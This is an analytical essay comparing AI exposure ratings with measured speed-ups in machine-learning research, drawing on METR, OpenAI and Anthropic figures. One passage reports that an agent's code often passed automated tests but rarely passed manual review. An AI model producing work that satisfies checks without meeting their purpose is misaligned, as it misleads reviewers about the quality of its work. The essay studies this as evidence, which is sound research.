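| Writing experiment code | 1 | 1.03 | Medium ? | | | 0.84x |
| Writing inference and serving code | 0.5 ? | 1.03 | High ? | | 25% | |
| Troubleshooting infrastructure | 0.5 | 0.48 ? | High | | | Over 2x |
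| Monitoring runs | 0.5 | 0.48 ? | Medium | | 79% | |
| Optimizing a training script | 0.5 ? | 1.03 | High | | | |
| Analyzing results | 0.5 ? | 1.24 | Low | 1.2 | | |
| Writing up | 1 | 1.32 | Low | 2.0 | | |

Seven of the 30 evidence cells have a figure, and the two speed-up figures only loosely match the tasks they are listed under. The 0.84x comes from METR's 2025 trial on large software projects, not from research experiments. The "over 2x" comes from people reproducing published papers, which resembles troubleshooting because much of the work is getting unfamiliar software to run. Optimizing a script has no entry because the 1.8x from METR's pilot compares two AI models with each other, not work with and without AI. The table also leaves out people's estimates of their own speed-up, because the developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

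### Scoring the order

The usual way to test a predicted order is Spearman's rank correlation. The forecaster ranks the activities by their rating, ranks them again by the measurement, and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each activity. With $n$ activities and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

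Usage figures are available for three activities. Beta ranks writing up first, analysis second and choosing directions third. Usage on Claude follows the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. On Claude Code, the usage ratios are 1.7 for analysis, 1.1 for writing up and 0.3 for choosing directions. Analysis and writing up swap places, which lowers the correlation to 0.5. The ability scores rank the activities in the same order as beta, so their correlations are the same. The feedback ratings are low for all three activities, so they don't provide a ranking to correlate with usage.

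A perfect score on three activities is weak evidence, because a random order would get one time in six. Meeting the conventional 5% standard would take at least four activities in perfect order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. If all ten activities had figures, a rating without ties would need a correlation of about 0.56 to meet that standard.

Beta's score is also limited because beta takes only three values. Tied activities each get the average of the ranks they share, and the score is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. With three activities at 1, six at 0.5 and one at 0, beta can't score above 0.87, even if every difference it predicts is correct.

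Success rates exist for only two activities, too few for a meaningful correlation, but the forecaster can still count how many pairs of activities each rating ordered correctly. Four of the 45 possible pairs can be checked this way because both activities have figures on the same measure, which is use for three pairs and success for one. The two timed experiments don't make a fair pair because they used different people and tools.

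| Rating | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, with serving code as E2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Beta, with serving code as E1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability scores | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Feedback | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Owen's 2024 interviews | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Beta looks best and feedback worst, but the comparison is weak evidence for that ranking. The three pairs for use aren't independent, and the feedback rating's poor result depends on one pair, monitoring and serving code. That is also the only pair for which there was a prediction from the interviews.

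Anthropic probably has the data for a much better test. According to IT之家, the company built its automation index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into a tree whose most detailed level has 378 categories. If Anthropic published the automation level of each category, a rank correlation of about 0.1 would be enough to rule out chance. The test would still measure how much of the work AI does, not how much time it saves.

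### Where the ratings were right

The ratings were most clearly right about the contrast between writing code and choosing research directions. In OpenAI's records for January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent output, and high-level planning was still a minimal share in August. Those records measure output in tokens, which favors wordy activities, but Anthropic's study of scientists counted sessions, adjusted for working time, and also found that scientists used AI little for ideation.

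This contrast was easy to predict, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research. Anyone who guessed that AI would help more with engineering would have been right without rating any tasks. Exposure ratings are worth the effort only if they correctly rank tasks within engineering or within research.

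Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR on a wider range of tasks than before. Some of the new tasks called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

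The METR result counts against the E1 label for designing experiments, because designing an evaluation, though not quite the same task, also requires a sense of what could be learned from a result. It fits the low feedback rating and the skill regression in *GPTs are GPTs*, in which science and critical thinking had negative coefficients. The label instead followed the rubric's worked example about theoretical expertise, which seems to have been a worse guide here than the regression.

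Anthropic found that a model's proposed next step beat the human choice 64% of the time, which points the other way. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used tasks of different sizes. A model proposing the next step in a session can work from everything in that session, but to design an evaluation it has to decide what is worth measuring. "Designing experiments" covers both tasks, so giving it a single label was probably a mistake.

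Newsroom America attributes AI's lag at judgment to training by reward, which works well where software can check the answers and less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The same mechanism motivated the feedback rating, so that rating deserves more credit than its score of zero out of one suggests.

### Monitoring and serving code

Exposure scores can wrongly rank writing inference and serving code above monitoring runs. Monitoring needs added software, so its beta is only 0.5, while a rater who treats all coding alike would give serving code a beta of 1, meaning fully exposed. Yet OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of monitoring tasks and only 25% of serving-code tasks.

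The ability scores and the feedback ratings also ranked serving code as easier to automate than monitoring. Of the sources in the table of pairs, only Owen's interviewees rated monitoring as easier. These eight people, who knew the work, did better on this pair than the three formal methods, but one pair is too few to generalize from.

Whether this counts against the Eloundou rubric depends on serving code's label. If the label is E2, as in the table, beta predicts no difference, which is uninformative but not wrong.

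Even with the E1 label, a higher success rate doesn't always mean a larger speed-up. Suppose requests and checks take the same share of the original time in both activities, and a failed attempt at monitoring saves no work. AI fails at monitoring 21% of the time, so redoing the failed work takes an average of 21% of the original time. AI fails at serving code 75% of the time, but people only have to finish what each failed attempt leaves undone. If those failed attempts save more than 72% of the work, AI speeds up serving code more than monitoring.

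That condition is demanding but not absurd. OpenAI found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, which suggests that many attempts need only some guidance to succeed. Failures at monitoring can also waste an unusual amount of time. If a missed fault takes up twice as much of the researcher's time as watching the run would have, failed attempts at serving code need to save only 44% of the work.

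Agents probably are better at working alone on monitoring, at least on the tasks researchers give them, because the gap in success rates is so large. If so, anyone who used beta to predict automation would have been wrong here. Beta may or may not have been wrong about time saved, which is what the rubric asks raters to judge.

### Testing the explanations

**The ratings are old.** When Eloundou and colleagues collected their labels, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models, although *GPTs are GPTs* says that GPT-4's capabilities strongly motivated the rubric. Age is a good explanation for the ratings that were too low. For example, current agents can watch a training run, which a chat model that sees only pasted text can't do.

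The age of the ratings can't explain why some were too high. The agents that succeeded at 25% of serving-code tasks and the tools that slowed METR's developers to 0.84x their speed without AI were all better than anything available to the 2023 raters. Re-rating with newer models might make the problem worse. Most of the newer models in the study by Mouchel and colleagues gave E1 ratings more often than GPT-4 did, so they might also be more likely to rate serving code E1.

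**Agents now supply the missing software.** This is the best explanation for the monitoring case. An agent that reads the logs on a schedule is the kind of software that tasks labeled E2 were thought to need. *GPTs are GPTs* anticipated this, noting that GPT-4 doesn't know the time but that it's "easy enough to give it a watch". It also suggested that models might help build the tools that make them more useful, and named coding assistance for machine learning researchers as one application.

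On this view, the E2 label for monitoring was right and beta's half credit was out of date. But the same agents can search a codebase and run tests, so serving code should have benefited too. If every E2 activity now gets full credit, nine of the ten activities tie at 1, which leaves almost no ranking to test.

**The task statements are too broad.** The sample of O\*NET tasks in *GPTs are GPTs* includes one similar to run monitoring, "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems", for computer systems engineers and architects. Like "write code", it covers work of very different difficulty.

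Splitting coding into experiment code and serving code removes the false prediction, because it moves serving code from E1 to E2. But it doesn't produce the correct prediction, because nothing in the rubric would lead a rater to put serving code below monitoring, however precisely someone described the two tasks.

OpenAI's categories may also be too broad. "Inference and serving code" could include both changing a setting and rewriting the software that divides a model among many chips. If agents succeed at nearly all the small changes and almost none of the large ones, the 25% figure is far from their success rate on either kind.

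**Checking takes too long.** METR's 2025 trial is the best evidence for this explanation, since developers spent time reviewing AI output and cleaning up code. METR also ran an agent alone on a small set of tasks from that trial. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review (METR progress report, 2025).

The same finding casts doubt on the high feedback rating for serving code. The rating was based on software being able to test speed and correct output. If the code also has to be easy for colleagues to maintain, software can check only part of what matters, and "medium" would be more accurate. But the time people spend checking can't by itself explain the gap between 79% and 25%, because a success rate doesn't include that time.

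**The gains appear as more output.** Someone who runs several agents in parallel may get far more done without spending less time on the work.

Working habits seem to be changing in this way. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. The habit is less common outside the company, but Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

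Extra output could explain why Anthropic's staff reported spending only a little less time on each kind of work. It doesn't explain METR's 0.84x, because the developers listed their tasks before METR decided which ones allowed AI. It also doesn't fit Hua's finding that developers proposed about as many code changes without Claude Fable 5 as with it.

Researchers choose what to delegate, so if they give agents the easy monitoring tasks and the hard serving code, the two success rates exaggerate the difference in what agents can do. For agents to succeed at 79% of all serving code, researchers would have to be keeping 72% of those tasks for themselves, and agents would have to be able to do every one of the tasks they kept. It is very hard to believe that people who use agents all day would hold back so many tasks that agents could do.

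Milder selection could still explain a good part of the gap. Suppose researchers delegate 70% of both kinds of work, and agents would succeed at 40% of the monitoring tasks and 60% of the serving-code tasks that researchers keep for themselves. The success rates over all tasks would then be 67% for monitoring and 36% for serving code, which would shrink the gap from 54 percentage points to about 32.

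No single explanation covers all the misses. Added software explains the miss on monitoring, and time spent checking the AI's output explains much of the slowdown in METR's trial. For serving code, the most plausible explanation combines broad categories, some selection effects, and a real weakness of agents on large systems where a change has to meet many requirements at once. The published figures aren't enough to separate these three factors.

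Several of the explanations also depend on changing a label after the result is known. A forecaster can reasonably learn from a miss that serving code should have been rated E2 with medium feedback, but then has to test the revised labels on new data, because almost any rating can be made to fit two success rates.

### "Exposure is not a forecast"

*GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues, states limits that fairly answer some of this criticism. It makes no predictions about when people will develop or adopt language models, and it warns that "technical feasibility does not guarantee labor productivity or automation outcomes". It describes its scores as a measure of what is feasible now, which will necessarily miss changes in the technology's potential.

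This defense applies to any miss that comes from people not using AI. Researchers might rarely ask AI to design experiments because they prefer to do it themselves, so low use alone wouldn't refute an E1 label. The defense also applies to E2 activities that showed no gain before the software existed, and to monitoring, where the technology changed after the raters had finished. The paper never ranked the activities within machine learning research, so a forecaster who uses beta to rank them is responsible for the result.

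Developers in METR's trial had the model, tried to use it and took longer. Low adoption can't explain that result, so the trial is evidence against labeling all coding E1, even though its developers were unusually experienced.

If the reply means that exposure scores don't predict what will happen even once people have good tools and want to use them, it also makes the scores of little interest to anyone who forecasts AI research. The labels are more useful when read as forecasts that the speed-up will reach 2x if the software exists and people adopt it. Researchers at the leading laboratories now nearly meet both conditions, so the labels should face a stricter test there than in the economy as a whole.

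### From exposed tasks to faster research

A different error is to read a summed score as a speed-up. If 60% of a researcher's work is exposed, it is tempting to say that AI makes the researcher 60% faster, or that 60% of the work disappears. Neither follows. Let $w_i$ be the share of working time that activity $i$ took before AI, with the shares adding up to 1, and let $S_i$ be its speed-up. The overall speed-up is

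$$S_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / S_i}$$

If AI halves the time for 60% of the work and does nothing for the rest, the work takes 0.6/2 + 0.4, or 0.7, of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1/0.7, or 1.43x. The rubric requires a saving of at least half, so some tasks may speed up by much more, but even if the exposed 60% took no time, the overall speed-up would be 2.5x. If all the labels are right, a score of 0.6 is therefore compatible with any speed-up from 1.43x to 2.5x.

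The choice between alpha and zeta makes a large difference. Suppose the ten research activities took equal time, which they surely don't, and AI made every exposed activity twice as fast. Counting only the three E1 activities (alpha) gives an overall speedup of 1.18x, and counting the E2 activities as well (zeta) gives 1.82x. Beta is hard to use in the formula because its half credit isn't an estimate of time saved.

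Exposure scores usually weight tasks equally or by importance, but the speedup formula weights them by hours. If the exposed 60% of a researcher's tasks take only 30% of the time, doubling the speed of those tasks gives an overall speedup of 1.18x, rather than the 1.43x implied by equal weighting.

AI can also slow some activities down. Suppose a team spends 40% of its time coding, 10% reviewing colleagues' code, and 50% on everything else. If AI makes coding four times as fast and changes nothing else, the team's overall speedup is 1.43x. If the extra code also doubles the time spent on review, $S_i$ for review is 0.5 and the overall speedup falls to 1.25x. Anthropic calls its code review bottleneck a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

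Researchers' valuation of their agents gives a rough comparison. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the implied speed-up is 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. But the question was hypothetical, the respondents had good reason to like the tools, and a team can probably manage without colleagues more easily for three months than permanently.

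The formula also counts only people's working time. If a research project spends half its duration waiting for experiments to finish and the rest on human work, and AI halves the time needed for 60% of that work, the project finishes only 1.18 times as fast. AI can speed up labor much more than it speeds up progress.

### The pace at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside attempt to measure progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said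 they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes mainly from an index of model capability that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

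Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives an AI speed-up of about 1.7x.

The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the result surprised METR's team, which hadn't expected substantial acceleration, but finds no reason for the surprise.

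Anthropic's own account was close to METR's but sounded quite different. Its public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. A cutoff at two is awkward here, as it is in the Eloundou rubric, because it doesn't distinguish a speedup of 1.97 from one of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

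News reports tended to omit the restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says only that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. The restriction matters for exposure ratings because the feedback rating predicts that AI will do best on tasks with clear answers. If models improve twice as fast at coding and no faster at research judgment, a benchmark made up mostly of coding would still show the rate of improvement doubling.

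By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

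The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. They used different indexes, and an overall gain of 1.1x or 1.2x could easily be too small to detect in a noisy capability index. Google DeepMind's researchers may also spend less of their time on the work that agents do well, or wait longer for computing power. Its report is at least a reason not to infer faster progress from the share of code that AI writes.

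METR's 1.7x is close to the 1.82x that zeta gave for the ten activities, but the match is not good evidence for the exposure scores. The 1.82x assumes that the activities take equal time and that AI makes the exposed ones exactly twice as fast. It also measures working time rather than how fast models improve. Even if progress followed working time, an overall 1.7x could come from a 3.2x speed-up on 60% of the work and none on the rest, or from 1.7x on everything. Exposure ratings would be useful for predicting the bottleneck only in the first case, and neither company has published the speed-ups by activity that would distinguish the two.
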